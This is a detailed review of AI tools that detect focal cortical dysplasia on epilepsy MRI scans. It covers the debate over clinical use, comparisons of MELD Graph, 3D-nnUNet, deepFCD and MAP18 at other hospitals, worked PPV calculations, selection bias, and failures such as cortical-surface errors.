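Many hospitals already use this software. By April 2023 the MELD team had issued 53 site codes for its older classifier to 35 epilepsy centres, according to the MELD Project's *Interpretable surface-based detection of FCDs*. By December 2025, ten months after the main MELD Graph paper, the project reported that more than 100 hospitals were using the new program "as a research tool".

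Specialists disagree about whether hospitals should use AI for epilepsy imaging yet. Some want specialist centres to use the software now, as a second look that an expert checks. Others want prospective evidence, certification or better scans first. Most people hold more than one of these views, including some of the software's developers.

### Use it now, with an expert checking

The case for using these tools now rests on the harm caused by missed lesions. Ripart and colleagues argue that a team may not offer surgery if it isn't confident where the lesion is, and that the extra tests needed to find it delay the operation. The longer a person has epilepsy, the worse the surgical results tend to be and the more their thinking and memory suffer. A missed lesion can delay a child's surgery by years, while a radiologist can check a false mark in a few minutes.

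Several of the paper's authors made this case in King's College London's *AI to diagnose invisible brain abnormalities in people with epilepsy* (2025). Helen Cross, a paediatric neurologist and then president of the ILAE, said that many children she sees go through "years of seizures and investigations before we find a lesion". Luca De Palma, of the Bambino Gesù Children's Hospital in Italy, described a 12-year-old boy with daily seizures who had tried nine medicines. MELD Graph marked a subtle lesion that many radiologists had missed. Konrad Wagstyl, one of the project's leaders, said that radiologists are "inundated with images" and that the software could spare patients costly tests. The release estimates that it could save Britain's National Health Service up to £55,000 per patient, but doesn't show the calculation.

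Ripart describes more cases in her talk. A ten-year-old boy in South Africa had up to 70 seizures a day, and seven of his scans had been read as negative before a neuroradiologist confirmed a spot that MELD had marked. In Tashkent, a four-year-old had an EEG and seizures that did not point clearly to any part of the brain. MELD marked a spot, and Felice D'Arco, a radiologist at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, confirmed it. Ripart mentions no operation or tissue result for either child, so "confirmed" means only that an expert who had seen the mark agreed with it.

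Walger and colleagues endorse these tools most plainly, writing that they "strongly encourage integrating available approaches into clinical practice". They include the leaders of the MELD Project and MAP18's author, so they know the software well but also have a stake in it. An article in Practical Neurology similarly argues that, for people being assessed for surgery, a normal MRI report "should no longer end the diagnostic workup". It recommends sending them to comprehensive epilepsy centres, where software can supplement an expert's reading.

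None of these people proposes operating because of a mark alone. The MELD Project's *Interpretation of the MELD Graph pipeline results* describes how to check the marks. The program produces a report with a page for each cluster, showing its position, size, confidence score and the measurements that look abnormal. The user then goes back to the T1-weighted and FLAIR images to see whether a dysplasia is visible after all, and looks for artefacts that could have caused a false detection.

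The user also has to check that the computed surfaces follow the real edges of the cortex. If they don't, the user must work out why. If the software made a mistake, the mark should be discarded. If a dysplasia distorted the surface, part of the lesion may lie beside the mark. The guide warns users to expect false clusters and to review all of them with an experienced radiologist.

This safeguard is a problem for the argument because the patients with most to gain are those whose lesion a general radiologist missed and who never reached a specialist. If only specialist centres use the software, its patients will already be getting the kind of expert assessment that found most of the overlooked lesions in the Frankfurt study. Ripart and colleagues include early review by a general radiologist among the five points where they think detection tools could help, along with expert review, the surgical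 conference, electrode planning and resection planning. But general hospitals are the least likely to have someone who can check the software's marks.

Dell'Orco, De Vita and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based detection of focal cortical dysplasia in children*, accept the software as decision support but reject it as an independent screening system. This position would rule out a general hospital using it without expert review.

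### Wait for proof that patients benefit

Chari, Adler and colleagues ran a small prospective study in which surgeons could add SEEG electrodes at places the software had marked. In *Lesion detection in epilepsy surgery* (2023), they call for "robust prospective evaluation before routine clinical adoption".

The reasoning is that a correct mark leads to a patient without seizures only if several other things happen. A reader has to believe the right mark and dismiss the wrong ones, the team has to change its plan because of it, and the tissue has to be both the source of the seizures and safe to remove. If the team would have found the spot anyway, the software has added nothing. The developers' accuracy figures measure only the overlap between a mark and an expert's outline. Walger and colleagues point out that because deepFCD also marks several false clusters per patient, nobody knows whether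 a clinician using it would diagnose as many patients as its detection rate suggests.

Walger and colleagues therefore want researchers to ultimately judge the software by quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by the person's health. They would also accept earlier signs of benefit, such as faster diagnosis or more patients admitted to surgery. Ripart and colleagues say that prospective studies should assess whether MELD Graph speeds diagnosis, changes treatment and improves outcomes.

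People who want trials first also argue that false marks can harm patients, because a team that takes one seriously may put an electrode into healthy brain. Dell'Orco and colleagues warn that doctors who read too much into false marks could order unnecessary investigations or choose ineffective treatment. They worry about missed lesions too, because a report with no marks cannot rule out a dysplasia and could delay a needed referral.

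Accurate marks may not help patients if the delay lies elsewhere in their care. Kountcheva (2025), in *AI tool detects epilepsy causes that doctors miss*, quotes Tom Shillito of the British charity Epilepsy Action, who welcomed MELD Graph but said that it "does not solve the problem of the healthcare crisis". The charity calculated that England has 78% fewer epilepsy specialist nurses than the recommended nine per 500,000 people. Shillito wasn't arguing for delaying the tool's introduction, but his point is a reason to measure what happens to patients, since finding more lesions could lengthen the queue for assessment.

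Trials are slow, which is the obvious objection to waiting for them. The SEEG study was published in the same year as the design of MELD Graph, so it presumably tested an older program, and any trial of MELD Graph may also be out of date by the time it is published. Meanwhile, some patients with overlooked lesions will go without surgery. But each hospital that adopts the software makes a fair comparison harder, because fewer hospitals remain to provide ordinary care as the control.

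### Use only certified products

Medical-device regulation starts from the maker's "intended use", a legal statement of what a product does, which patients it is for and who will use it. The maker has to show that the product is fit for that use before selling it for patient care. Of the views from epilepsy specialists, the one in Practical Neurology comes closest to this, since it lists both regulatory approval and prospective studies as necessary before clinical use becomes routine. The journal reported in 2026 that none of the FCD detection tools it reviewed had approval. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore keep all of them out of patient care for now, even where national law lets hospitals use research software.

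The best argument for certification comes from the MELD team's documentation. The MELD Project's *MELD Graph* guide states that the program is for research only, that no agency has reviewed or approved it, and that any clinical use is "at the sole risk of the party engaged in such application". The developers give no warranty that its results will be useful, and describe themselves as a small team with one day a week in total to support MELD Graph and AID-HS. The guide is candid about what an academic group can offer, but it leaves a hospital with little recourse if a fault harms someone. A certified product has a named maker that must monitor and correct faults.

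The guide also shows that suitable patients are hard to define. The developers intend MELD Graph for people with suspected FCD, and advise against using it in people with suspected HS, tuberous sclerosis (a genetic disease that causes multiple brain lesions), cavities from earlier surgery or other causes of focal epilepsy. When the scan looks normal, clinicians therefore have to make part of the diagnosis without its help before they can decide who is suitable.

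The developers' advice also changes. After users reported inconsistent results, they recommended relying mainly on T1-weighted scans and treating marks from runs that include FLAIR with extra caution, though elsewhere in the same guide they still advise including FLAIR. Dell'Orco and colleagues had finished their original analysis when a new version came with advice to exclude patients with tuberous sclerosis, so they removed one patient. A hospital that had already acted on a report could not undo its decision in the same way. Walger and colleagues favour using such software now, but concede that broad access to it "cannot rely solely on researchers", because someone has to maintain it for years.

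Critics of this view can reply that a certificate only covers what the maker claims. A company that claims its product highlights unusual cortex for a radiologist to inspect may be able to prove that without showing that the product improved anyone's surgery. Certification also costs money, which is a problem for a team that gives its program away. Free release also has a safety benefit because others can test the code independently, which is partly why Ripart and colleagues published theirs.

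### Improve the scan and the reading first

Practical Neurology argues that the scans, as well as the algorithms, may limit current performance. Software can't find a lesion that doesn't show in the image, and most programs use ordinary T1-weighted and FLAIR images from 1.5 or 3 tesla scanners. Newer methods, such as 3D-EDGE (a sequence that emphasises the border between grey and white matter) and scanning at 7 tesla, can reveal dysplasias that these images show poorly.

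The article illustrates this with a patient in whom MELD Graph wrongly marked a spot in the right frontal lobe and missed a dysplasia at the bottom of a sulcus, which experts saw on 3D-EDGE and another newer sequence. Its authors add that, in their unpublished experience, MELD Graph has found fewer than half of the dysplasias that experts later identified at 7 tesla. Those lesions are probably harder to detect than average, since the patients needed a further scan, but they are also the ones doctors most want help finding.

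A specialist can reread scans without new equipment, and the Frankfurt figures suggest that this can find a great deal, at least when the specialist also has better images and the patient's other test results. In 2023 Walger and colleagues judged that a program limited to one mark per patient, roughly as an expert reports, performed far worse than experts in ordinary clinical work. That comparison predates MELD Graph, which makes far fewer false marks than the programs they reviewed.

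The argument for better scans is weaker when a reader overlooked a visible abnormality, because software or a second reader might find it in the same scan. Walger and colleagues also describe scans with faint features that mean little on their own but become convincing when read with the EEG and the pattern of the seizures. A specialist who knows those findings has an advantage over the programs available in 2023, none of which used such clinical information.

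Putting scans first is difficult in practice because 7-tesla scanners and epilepsy neuroradiologists are both scarce. Software can run on a scan the patient has already had, and in the Tashkent case it gave a radiologist in London a particular spot to check. The two approaches can also be combined, and Ripart's talk describes collaborators running MELD Graph on images from ultra-high-field scanners. Practical Neurology advises against using software, expert review or advanced MRI in isolation, but it doesn't ask hospitals to delay using the software until they have better scanners.

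### People who hold several views

Practical Neurology's article supports all four positions to some degree, and the MELD team comes close to doing so. Sophie Adler and Wagstyl lead the project and run workshops to train clinicians around the world. They also helped write the software, whose guide states that it is not approved for clinical use, and co-wrote the SEEG study, which called for prospective evaluation before routine use. Cross and D'Arco co-wrote that study too. Cross spoke for MELD Graph in the press release, while D'Arco checked the Tashkent scan and later joined Dell'Orco and colleagues in warning against uncritical use.

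Most of this is consistent if "routine" means general use without special supervision. Doctors can run the program on a few difficult cases, have a neuroradiologist check every area it marks, and still think a national rollout needs a trial. But the distinction is less clear once more than 100 hospitals have the software, and the team's public statements add to the confusion. King's College London described the tool as "not yet clinically available" in a release that also quoted Ripart as pleased that doctors in the UK, Chile, India and France had used the team's tools to help their own patients. That is clinical use, regardless of how the licence describes it. In her talk, the words "not a regulated medical device" appear on a slide headed "Translation into clinical practice".

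### Where the views part

The four positions differ on five questions. Few of the people quoted above have answered all five, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Use now, with expert checks | Trials first | Certified products only | Better scans and rereading first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does performance hold up at other hospitals? | Well enough for a second look | Perhaps, but accuracy doesn't prove benefit | Only where the maker has tested it | Only as far as the scans allow |
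| How does the software fail in use? | Mostly in ways a trained reader can spot | In ways that only a planned study will count properly | In ways that a responsible maker must track and fix | Mainly by missing lesions that the scan shows poorly |
| Does it help patients? | Yes, some already | Unknown until researchers measure it during care | It should, if the product is fit for its stated use | Less than a better scan or an expert's rereading would |
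| Do clinicians rely on it sensibly? | Yes, if specialists review every mark | Not reliably, since a false mark can sway an expert | Yes, if the maker defines and trains the users | Not always, since an unmarked scan may end the search too early |
| Does certification test the right things? | Only partly, and expert review matters more | Not unless it requires evidence of benefit | Yes, as a minimum | Not if the test cases are lesions that ordinary scans show well |

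The answers would matter more to some people than to others. Good results at new hospitals would strengthen the case for use now but would barely move those who want a trial, because they doubt what happens after the software marks a scan correctly. Evidence that experts often accept false marks would do more to weaken the case for use now, which depends on experts catching them. A successful trial would satisfy those who asked for one, but hospitals would still have no manufacturer responsible for the software.

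## How well detection holds up at other hospitals

Several groups have tested these programs on patients whose scans weren't used in training. The programs usually find between half and three-quarters of the lesions, somewhat fewer than their developers reported. Most also mark something in many people who have no FCD. These false positives matter more in a clinic than in a study, because most people a clinic scans probably don't have FCD. One recent test reports detection above 90%, but its patients' lesions were easier than usual to find.

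### Pooled results from 41 studies

Dashtkoohi, Ghadimi and colleagues (2025), in *Focal cortical dysplasia detection by artificial intelligence using MRI*, combined the results of 41 studies. In internal validation, where the test patients come from the same source as the training patients, pooled sensitivity was 81% and specificity 92%. In external validation, sensitivity was 73% and specificity 66%, so the share of lesion-free people with a false alarm rose from 8% to 34%.

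This gap doesn't show how any one program's performance changes at a new hospital. Many programs have never been tested externally, so the two averages describe different sets of software, and the studies also differ in what they count as a correct detection. *MRI techniques for detecting focal cortical dysplasia* (2026), a systematic review of 68 studies covering a wider range of imaging methods, did not pool results because the studies differed too much. Testing several programs on the same scans and scoring them all by one rule is more informative.

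### Six programs on the same scans

Kersting and colleagues did this with the 126 patients and 85 healthy controls on whom they tested their own 3D-nnUNet. They also ran deepFCD, MAP18, the 2022 MELD classifier and their two slice-based networks. For MAP18 they left out the 64 patients from Zurich, because its developer had used Zurich cases for training. These are the results for the four stronger programs:

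| Program | Lesions found (boxes match) | Lesions found (centre of mark inside lesion) | Controls with no marks | Marks per patient | Marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepFCD | 82% | 80% | 0% | 24.7 | 3% |
| 3D-nnUNet | 55% | 64% | 86% | 0.9 | 63% |
| MELD, 2022 | 49% | 48% | 55% | 2.1 | 26% |
| MAP18 | 29% | 66% | 51% | 3.5 | 8% |

deepFCD found the most lesions, but it made 3,109 marks in 126 patients and only 107 were correct. Its developers had reported about six false marks per patient. The number varied by hospital, from 12 marks per patient in Bonn to 33 in Zurich, which suggests that the program is sensitive to differences between scanners or protocols. With 25 marks in a brain, some will land on the lesion by luck, and a radiologist who checks them all is close to rereading the whole scan. Kersting and colleagues did not use deepFCD's confidence ranking to discard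 weak marks. Doing so might have made the output more manageable, at the cost of some lesions.

MAP18's result depends almost entirely on the scoring rule. Its marks are small, less than half a millilitre on average, so a box drawn around one rarely matches a box drawn around the whole lesion. If a doctor only needs to know where to look, 66% is the fairer figure.

To rank the programs, Kersting and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision ($P$), another name for cluster-level PPV, with sensitivity ($S$):

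$$F_1=\frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

3D-nnUNet scored 0.58, MELD 0.35, MAP18 0.13 and deepFCD 0.07. The score weights false marks and missed lesions about equally, which few epilepsy specialists would accept. Kersting and colleagues acknowledge that the detection rate may matter more in the clinic, and that nobody has established how many false marks doctors can tolerate.

The detection rates also varied from one hospital to another:

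| Program | Bonn (28 patients) | Berlin (10) | Frankfurt (24) | Zurich (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepFCD | 68% | 80% | 92% | 84% |
| 3D-nnUNet | 50% | 10% | 75% | 56% |
| MELD, 2022 | 46% | 50% | 54% | 48% |
| MAP18 | 21% | 30% | 38% | 56% (Zurich cases used in training) |

3D-nnUNet was trained on patients from Bonn, and its detection rate was 77% on the Bonn patients used during its development. It did at least as well in Frankfurt and Zurich as on new patients from Bonn. So for adults, detection dropped sharply on new patients, and moving to new hospitals added little to the drop. MAP18's results also support this, since its detection rate in Zurich was about twice its rate elsewhere.

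The Berlin patients were all children, with a mean age of 7.5 years, and 3D-nnUNet found only one of the ten lesions. However, the centre of one of its marks fell inside the lesion in five of the ten cases, so the program often marked the right place but drew the wrong outline.

MELD varied least. Kersting and colleagues suggest that harmonisation may explain this, and they had enough scans from each hospital to do it.

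The specificity figures are weaker evidence than the detection rates because all 85 controls came from Bonn. Bonn is 3D-nnUNet's home hospital, so its 86% specificity isn't an external result. The paper gives the controls' mean age as 7.1 years, while the patients averaged about 28. If the 7.1 figure is correct, the specificity figures come from young children and may not apply to adults.

*Application of preoperative MRI lesion identification algorithm* (Hom, Illapani and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2022 MELD classifier on children and young adults at Children's National Hospital in Washington. The classifier found 54% of lesions in 39 patients with FCD and drug-resistant epilepsy, and 44% in a small MRI-negative group. On a public set of 85 patients from Bonn, the reported sensitivity was 68%, but only 68 of the 85 scans were processed successfully. Sensitivity falls to about 54% if the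 other 17 count as misses, as they would in practice because the doctor would get no result. Kersting and colleagues, using their stricter rule for a hit, found a sensitivity of 46% for the same program on 28 patients from the Bonn set.

### Tests of MELD Graph

Kersting and colleagues tested the older MELD program from 2022, not MELD Graph as some later articles imply. Practical Neurology attributes the steady results across the four centres to MELD Graph. *Enhanced detection of subtle cortical abnormalities in focal epilepsy* also mixes the two versions, describing a graph network and giving its detection rates alongside the number of patients from the 2022 study. *AI in epilepsy neuroimaging*, a 2026 review, correctly calls the tested program "MELD MLP", after the multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network. Because of this confusion, a hospital might credit MELD Graph with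 a consistency that this comparison never measured, or blame it for the older program's many false marks.

In *Pipeline evaluation of a state-of-the-art AI algorithm*, Esmeraldo, Chambers and colleagues (2026) tested MELD Graph on two public collections, one from Bonn and one called IDEAS, with 120 patients and 121 controls in total. To imitate a hospital that has just installed the program, they changed no settings and did no harmonisation. After an automatic quality check removed three people, sensitivity was 69%, specificity 44% and cluster-level PPV 75%. The developers' figures without harmonisation were 70%, 39% and 70%.

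This close match is good evidence that other people can reproduce the developers' results. The evidence may not be fully independent, though, because two of the Bonn researchers also co-wrote the MELD Graph paper, so both sets of figures could include some of the same patients. The PPV comes only from patients with an FCD, as it did in the developers' paper. In the 121 controls, every mark was false except one, which was on an old stroke that nobody had recorded.

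### Two programs in 70 children

Dell'Orco and colleagues compared MELD Graph with 3D-nnUNet at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Their study included 34 children whose original radiology report described an FCD and 36 whose report described no lesion that could explain their seizures. The second group is a more realistic comparison than healthy volunteers. The study probably tested MELD Graph on new patients rather than at a new hospital, since the researchers had to exclude children who had been in MELD's training set.

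The paper reports a precision of 0.86 for MELD Graph. It also reports that the program made 24 marks that matched a known lesion and 25 that the radiologist could not confirm, which looks like a precision of about one half. Both figures are right. Dell'Orco and colleagues calculated precision only in the 34 children with a reported lesion, and just 4 of the 25 unconfirmed marks were in that group:

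$$\frac{24}{24+4}=0.86 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{24}{24+4+21}=0.49$$

The same calculation for both programs gives:

| | MELD Graph | 3D-nnUNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions found, of 38 | 24 (63%) | 18 (47%) |
| Unconfirmed marks in the 34 children with a lesion | 4 | 2 |
| Unconfirmed marks in the 36 MRI-negative children | 21 | 5 |
| Precision as reported | 86% | 90% |
| Precision over all 70 children | 49% | 72% |
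| MRI-negative children with no marks | 47% | 86% |

The researchers argue that including the MRI-negative children would be misleading, because they can add false marks but never true ones. That is a fair reason to report the groups separately. But a doctor looking at a mark in a new patient doesn't know which group the patient belongs to, and the 0.86 applies only to patients already known to have an FCD. The two programs look equally precise by the reported measure, but MELD Graph is clearly less precise when all the children are included.

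Some of the 21 marks might be on real lesions that the radiologist could not see. A paediatric neurologist compared the unconfirmed marks with each child's seizures and EEG, and found one that might fit. After seeing MELD Graph's output, the radiologist also accepted two lesions that the original reports had missed, but neither fitted the child's clinical findings. The researchers left both out of the calculations.

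The study provides little evidence about finding lesions that radiologists miss, because a radiologist had already reported all 38 of its lesions. Only 12 of the 34 children had a tissue result. Eight had FCD, two had a ganglioglioma (a type of tumour), one had scar-like tissue and one result was inconclusive.

Running both programs would help only modestly. Both found 15 of the 38 lesions, and both missed 11. MELD Graph alone found nine, and 3D-nnUNet alone found three. A hospital that followed up marks from either program would find 27 lesions (71%) but would get a false alarm in 20 of the 36 MRI-negative children. If it required both programs to flag a child, specificity would rise to 89% and sensitivity would fall to 44%.

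MELD Graph's developers advise relying mainly on T1-weighted scans. When Dell'Orco and colleagues also ran the tool without FLAIR, it found 21 lesions instead of 24 and made just as many false marks in the MRI-negative children, so the advice would not have helped at this hospital.

Their paper also quotes a 2026 evaluation of MELD Graph by Kaas and colleagues, whose patients included some with tumours, cysts and old injuries. Per-patient sensitivity was 76% and specificity was 47%. These results are fairly consistent with those from Berlin and the public data. In new patients, MELD Graph finds roughly 70% of those with a known lesion and marks something in slightly more than half of those without one.

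### What a flag means when one patient in five has an FCD

Suppose a clinic runs the software on 100 patients, of whom 20 have an FCD. Kersting and colleagues' counts show what would happen if their results applied there. 3D-nnUNet marked something in 99 of their 126 patients and in 12 of their 85 controls, so in the clinic it would flag about 16 of the 20 people with an FCD and 11 of the 80 without:

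$$\text{PPV}_{\text{patient}}=\frac{20\times\frac{99}{126}}{20\times\frac{99}{126}+80\times\frac{12}{85}}=\frac{15.7}{15.7+11.3}\approx 58\%$$

The program marked the actual lesion in only 69 of the 126, or about 11 of the 20, so just 41% of flagged patients would have an FCD that the software had correctly located. The same steps for all six programs give:

| Program | Flagged, of 20 with FCD | Lesion correctly marked, of 20 | Flagged, of 80 without FCD | Flagged patients who have an FCD | Flagged patients whose FCD is correctly marked |
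|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-nnUNet | 16 | 11 | 11 | 58% | 41% |
| MELD, 2022 | 18 | 10 | 36 | 33% | 18% |
| MAP18 | 16 | 6 | 40 | 29% | 10% |
| deepFCD | 20 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 16% |
| Flat-slice network | 7 | 3 | 4 | 65% | 24% |
| Thick-slice network | 15 | 3 | 62 | 19% | 3% |

Because deepFCD flags everyone, a flag does not help determine whether a patient has an FCD. Its marks could only help locate the lesion. The flat-slice network has the highest PPV in the fifth column but would correctly mark only three of the 20 lesions, so a good PPV alone is a poor reason to choose a program.

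For MELD Graph, Esmeraldo and colleagues' counts can be used instead. Based on these counts, about 27% of flagged patients would have an FCD, and 22% would have it correctly marked. The program would flag about 62 of the 100 patients, and around 46 of those would have no FCD.

When 3D-nnUNet marks nothing, a patient's chance of having an FCD drops from 20% to about 6%. That may help clinicians decide whom to examine first, but four of the 20 patients with an FCD would receive a blank report, and another five would have marks only in the wrong place.

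These calculations assume that healthy controls can stand in for patients who have epilepsy but no FCD. The results from the Berlin children are a rough check on that assumption. 3D-nnUNet left 86% of the MRI-negative children unmarked, the same share as among Kersting's healthy controls, so the assumption seems reasonable for that program. MELD Graph left 47% unmarked, somewhat fewer than the 56% to 60% of controls in its developers' tests. But Dell'Orco and colleagues excluded children with recognised tumours and other malformations, who are among the patients most likely to have areas marked. In a clinic that doesn't exclude them, false alarms for FCD would probably be more common, although a doctor might still find it useful to have a tumour marked.

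The pooled figures from the 41 studies show that the loss of specificity in external testing makes a flag much less reliable. If 20 of 100 patients had an FCD, about 72% of flagged patients would have one based on the internal results, compared with 35% based on the external results. Nearly all of that drop comes from extra false alarms rather than missed lesions.

### How easy cases raise the detection rate

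Bücheler, Reisert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of volume‐ and surface‐based magnetic resonance imaging morphometry algorithms*, report far higher detection than any other study. At the epilepsy centre in Freiburg, MELD Graph marked 32 of 34 lesions (94%) and MAP18 marked 33 (97%). The typical patient had no false marks from MELD Graph and three from MAP18. The choice of patients probably contributed more to these high detection rates than the lenient rule that counted any overlap as a hit.

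The researchers started with 124 surgical patients whose tissue showed FCD or a milder malformation. They excluded 67 because the lesion involved the tip of the temporal lobe, where the border between grey and white matter is often blurred for other reasons, 17 who lacked a high-contrast version of the T1-weighted scan, and eight who had an earlier or second operation. The remaining 32 patients had 34 lesions, of which 31 were type II and none was diagnosed as type I.

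Everyone in the study had a lesion clear enough for two people to outline on the scan, and a team had been confident enough to operate. Freiburg displays MAP18's marks in its ordinary image viewer, so some patients may have reached surgery because MAP18 had marked their lesion, while patients whose lesion it missed may never have entered the study. Because every patient had a lesion, the study cannot measure specificity.

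Bücheler and colleagues credit the results mainly to uniform, high-resolution scans from a single 3-tesla scanner. Better images probably helped, but they don't explain everything. In an earlier study that the team cites, MAP18 found only 73% of lesions on the same special type of scan, with the same minimum size for a mark.

The effect of selection is simple arithmetic. If a share $e$ of a study's lesions are easy, the sensitivity it reports is

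$$S=e\,S_{\text{easy}}+(1-e)\,S_{\text{hard}}$$

Suppose a program finds 90% of easy lesions and 40% of hard ones. It will find 85% of all lesions in a study where nine in ten are easy, but 65% in a clinic where only half are easy. In both settings, it will find only 40% of lesions in the patients it was bought to help, those whose lesions are hard to find.

Spitzer and colleagues found that the 2022 MELD classifier detected 85% of lesions in seizure-free patients who had type IIb lesions and both kinds of scan, compared with 59% to 67% in the full test group. Esmeraldo and colleagues scored how visible each lesion was to human readers and found that MELD Graph was more likely to detect those that stood out on T1-weighted images.

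Studies can also lose difficult cases before the analysis begins. Šanda, Holubová and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of imaging-based algorithms for detecting focal cortical dysplasia*, started with 30 children who had surgery in Prague and excluded six of the youngest, whose white matter was still immature. All 23 children in the final group had type II lesions, 20 of them type IIb. The researchers then identified regions where their algorithms often raised false alarms and excluded those regions from the final analysis. That may be a sensible improvement, but it needs testing on new patients.

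Type I lesions are the biggest gap. Šanda and colleagues cite detection rates on MRI of about 31% for type I and 90% for type IIb, and type I made up only 5% of the patients in the MELD Graph study, according to Practical Neurology. *Enhanced detection of subtle cortical abnormalities in focal epilepsy* reports that MELD, run on 7-tesla scans, marked six of seven lesions that were type I or that pathologists could not definitely call FCD. This is encouraging, but seven lesions are too few to establish a rate, and few hospitals have a 7-tesla scanner.

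Kersting and colleagues mention an earlier study in Bonn that found no significant difference in detection between patients with and without tissue confirmation. This is some evidence against a large selection effect, and having had an operation may matter less than the Freiburg result suggests. But a clinician had diagnosed an FCD in all of those patients, so the comparison leaves out people whose lesion nobody had found.

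The hospitals were also a selected group. Nearly all of these patients came from epilepsy centres or surgical programmes, and most had good 3-tesla scans. Kersting and colleagues excluded people whose scans were too poor to process, and Dell'Orco and colleagues excluded any scan blurred by movement or spoiled by dental braces. A general hospital with an older scanner would probably get worse results, but none of these studies tested one.

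### The test that would settle it

A better test would enrol every patient referred with suspected focal epilepsy at several hospitals that supplied no training data, including general hospitals. The researchers would fix the software version and its cut-off in advance, and count any scan the software fails to process as a miss. They would report false marks in all patients, with or without an FCD. Bücheler and colleagues want future studies to use harmonised scanning protocols. Such studies would show what the software can do in good conditions, but hospitals also need to know how it performs on the scans they already make.

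It would have to be fairly large. If the true sensitivity is about 70%, measuring it to within ten percentage points either way takes

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.7\times 0.3}{0.1^2}\approx 81$$

patients with an FCD. If one patient in five has one, that means enrolling about 400 people. Measuring sensitivity equally well in patients whose scans a specialist had read as normal would take about 80 such patients with an FCD that later proved real, and so a much larger study.

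Deciding who has an FCD is the hardest part. If the experts never see the software's marks, a very subtle lesion that the software marks correctly will count as a false alarm. If they do see the marks, they may see a lesion that isn't there. Experts could instead read each scan first without marks, then again with the software's marks mixed among decoys placed randomly in the cortex. If they accept decoys nearly as often as real marks, their agreement with the software is weak evidence that its marks are correct. Researchers would then use tissue, SEEG and at least a year of follow-up after surgery to settle as many cases as possible. Many patients will never have an operation, and the study should report them as unresolved instead of dropping them or counting them as free of FCD.

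## Where the software fails in daily hospital use

In most accuracy studies, researchers chose the scans, prepared the files and checked the output themselves. A hospital has to move each patient's scan from its archive to the program and return the program's marks to the radiologist, and any step can go wrong. Staff notice a crash because no report appears, but the more dangerous faults produce a report that looks normal. Most known examples come from MELD Graph, which has more steps than the other programs and the best-documented faults.

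### Getting the scan to the program

Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists also view them. The files are in DICOM format, which stores the patient's details and the scanner settings alongside the images. Research programs usually read a simpler format called NIfTI. At the Charité, Dell’Orco and colleagues exported the DICOM files from the PACS, converted them with a free program and sorted them into folders with standard names before running MELD Graph.

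An MRI examination contains many sets of images, and a user has to pick the right one for the software. The MELD Project specifies a three-dimensional T1-weighted scan made without gadolinium, an injected contrast agent that makes some tissues brighter. If the user picks a set made after the injection, the program may still produce a report, but from images unlike those it was trained on.

Preparing files by hand adds further risks. In the CRNL laboratory's *MELD graph* guide, users copy each scan into a folder, type the patient's code into a text file and fill in a table of personal details for harmonisation. According to the MELD Project's *FAQs*, a table saved with semicolons instead of commas can stop the program with an error message. A wrong age or two swapped codes would probably produce no message. A radiologist might spot the swap by comparing the report with the scan in the PACS,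 but probably nobody would notice the wrong age.

Hospitals can automate this step. *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* describes a server inside a radiology department's firewall that receives scans from the PACS. One module selects the right images, and others outline the prostate and any lesions. The same setup would work for brain scans, but staff would need to recheck the image selection whenever the scanning protocol changed.

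### Errors in the cortical surface

MELD Graph needs FreeSurfer to trace the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex. FreeSurfer finds the inner surface from the contrast between grey and white matter, which focal cortical dysplasia (FCD) tends to blur. If FreeSurfer draws the inner surface too far out, it treats the abnormal cortex as white matter. MELD Graph then cannot mark that tissue, because it only analyses what lies between the two surfaces.

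Esmeraldo and colleagues measured how often this happens. Two radiologists, with 21 and 4 years of neuroradiology experience, laid the surfaces over the scans of all 241 people in the study. They recorded a local failure if the surfaces left out more than 5 mm of brain tissue or at least half of the lesion. They allowed smaller errors because FreeSurfer makes them often. The two radiologists worked independently and agreed on 236 of the 241 people.

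| MELD Graph's errors | Total | With a local surface failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lesion but no marks | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| False clusters in patients | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| False clusters in controls | 88 | 14 (16%) |

The first row covers only half of the missed lesions. MELD Graph found the lesion in 82 of the 120 patients and missed it in 38. In 19 of those 38 patients, it marked the wrong place, and the paper counts a patient as a false negative only if the program marked nothing.

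To test whether the surface failures had caused the errors, the radiologists corrected FreeSurfer's white-matter map by hand, slice by slice, and ran MELD Graph again. In six patients whose lesions had been missed (four with no marks and two with only a false one), the program then found four of the lesions. The radiologists also corrected the surfaces of eight controls, and the false cluster linked to the surface error disappeared in six of them. This is good evidence that bad surfaces caused many of these mistakes.

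However, the overall gain was small. Four more lesions would raise detection from 82 to 86 of the 120 lesions (68% to 72%). Six of the eight controls still had a false mark somewhere after the correction, and two of the six patients gained a new one. The radiologists also knew where each lesion was. In a clinic, staff wouldn't know which part of the surface to correct, so they would have to inspect the whole cortex.

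Surface failures were more common in easily visible lesions. One dysplasia in the right frontal lobe received the highest visibility score, meaning that someone with no medical training could find it with minimal guidance. MELD Graph missed it because most of the lesion lay outside the cortex FreeSurfer had drawn. Lesions that were not confined to the bottom of a sulcus were almost eight times as likely to have a surface failure, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 33.

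This is somewhat reassuring, since a radiologist will probably see an obvious lesion without help. But a good surface reconstruction doesn't guarantee detection. FreeSurfer reconstructed the cortical surface well around bottom-of-sulcus lesions, yet MELD Graph detected them no more often than other lesions.

### Why the automatic check caught so few

MELD Graph's developers used an automatic quality check that flags people with extreme measurements across regions of the cortex. It is designed to catch scans with severe artefacts or with surfaces that are wrong over much of the brain. A misplaced border along a single fold affects too little of the cortex to stand out.

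In Esmeraldo's study, the check removed one patient and two controls. Surface failures still accounted for the same 4 of 19 patients without marks, 6 of 27 false clusters in patients and 10 of 82 in controls. In the developers' 2022 study, the check removed only 14 people from a cohort that included 618 patients. A stricter check could exclude patients with a real dysplasia, which also produces extreme measurements.

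Visual inspection can do better. At the Charité, two people independently rated every child's surfaces as good, borderline or unusable, looking most closely at scans with unusual automatic scores. They rated five of the 70 as borderline and excluded none. Three of those five children had a lesion. MELD Graph missed two of the three and made three false marks in the group. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a borderline rating is a good reason to distrust the report.

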